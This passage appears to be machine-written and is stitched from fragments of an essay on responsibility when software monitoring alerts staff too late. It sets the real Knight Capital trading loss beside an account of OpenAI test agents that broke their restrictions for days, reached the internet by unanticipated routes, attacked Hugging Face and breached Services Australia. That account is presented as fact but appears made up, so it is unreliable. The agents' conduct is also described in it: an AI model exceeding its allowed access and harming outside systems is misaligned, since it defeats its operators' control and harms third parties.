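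OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents had been breaking their restrictions for days. But OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight, and did not say how many false alarms the system produces. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

### Responsibility when the alert comes too late

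A supervisor on duty who is alerted only after a harm seems largely free of responsibility for it, because by then they can't prevent it. An OpenAI engineer who knew nothing of the earlier warnings and received no alert on 11 July had no reason to stop the tests that day, so it would be unfair to blame that engineer for the breach.

But somebody decided what to monitor, who would receive the alerts and what would stop the software automatically. According to this reply, the people who run the software have a duty to make sure there is enough time to intervene, and they are responsible for the harm because of the choices they made while they still had control.

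The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011, more than a year before the loss. It did not accuse any employee of reacting too slowly. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, in what SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings, so no court tested them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes among its lessons for other brokers the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

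Excusing everyone who learns of a harm too late would also reward companies for failing to monitor their software. A court can instead ask when the company would have learned of the danger with the monitoring it should have had, just as it can judge the drunk driver by a sober driver's reaction time.

Deciding what monitoring a company should have had is harder, because almost any accident looks preventable once investigators know which alarm was missing. The answer should depend on what the company could foresee and how much the precaution would have cost. Knight did badly by both standards. A mistake with test data had cost it nearly $7.5 million the previous October, and one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for losses. The SEC also found that a second technician could have prevented the disaster by checking the installation.

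OpenAI's responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face is also fairly clear, since it had received relevant alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The agents in those tests were not supposed to reach the internet, so a rule to stop any test in which one did would not have required anyone to judge what the agent was trying to do. Such a rule might not have worked, however, because the agents used routes that OpenAI had not anticipated.

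It is harder to blame OpenAI for the Australian breach itself. The breach came before both alerts, although a team had seen an agent use the internet without permission in May. The agent responsible for the breach had been told to look things up on public websites, so a monitor would have had to tell legitimate research from a break-in. OpenAI has much less excuse for the delay in telling Services Australia, because by then it knew what had happened.
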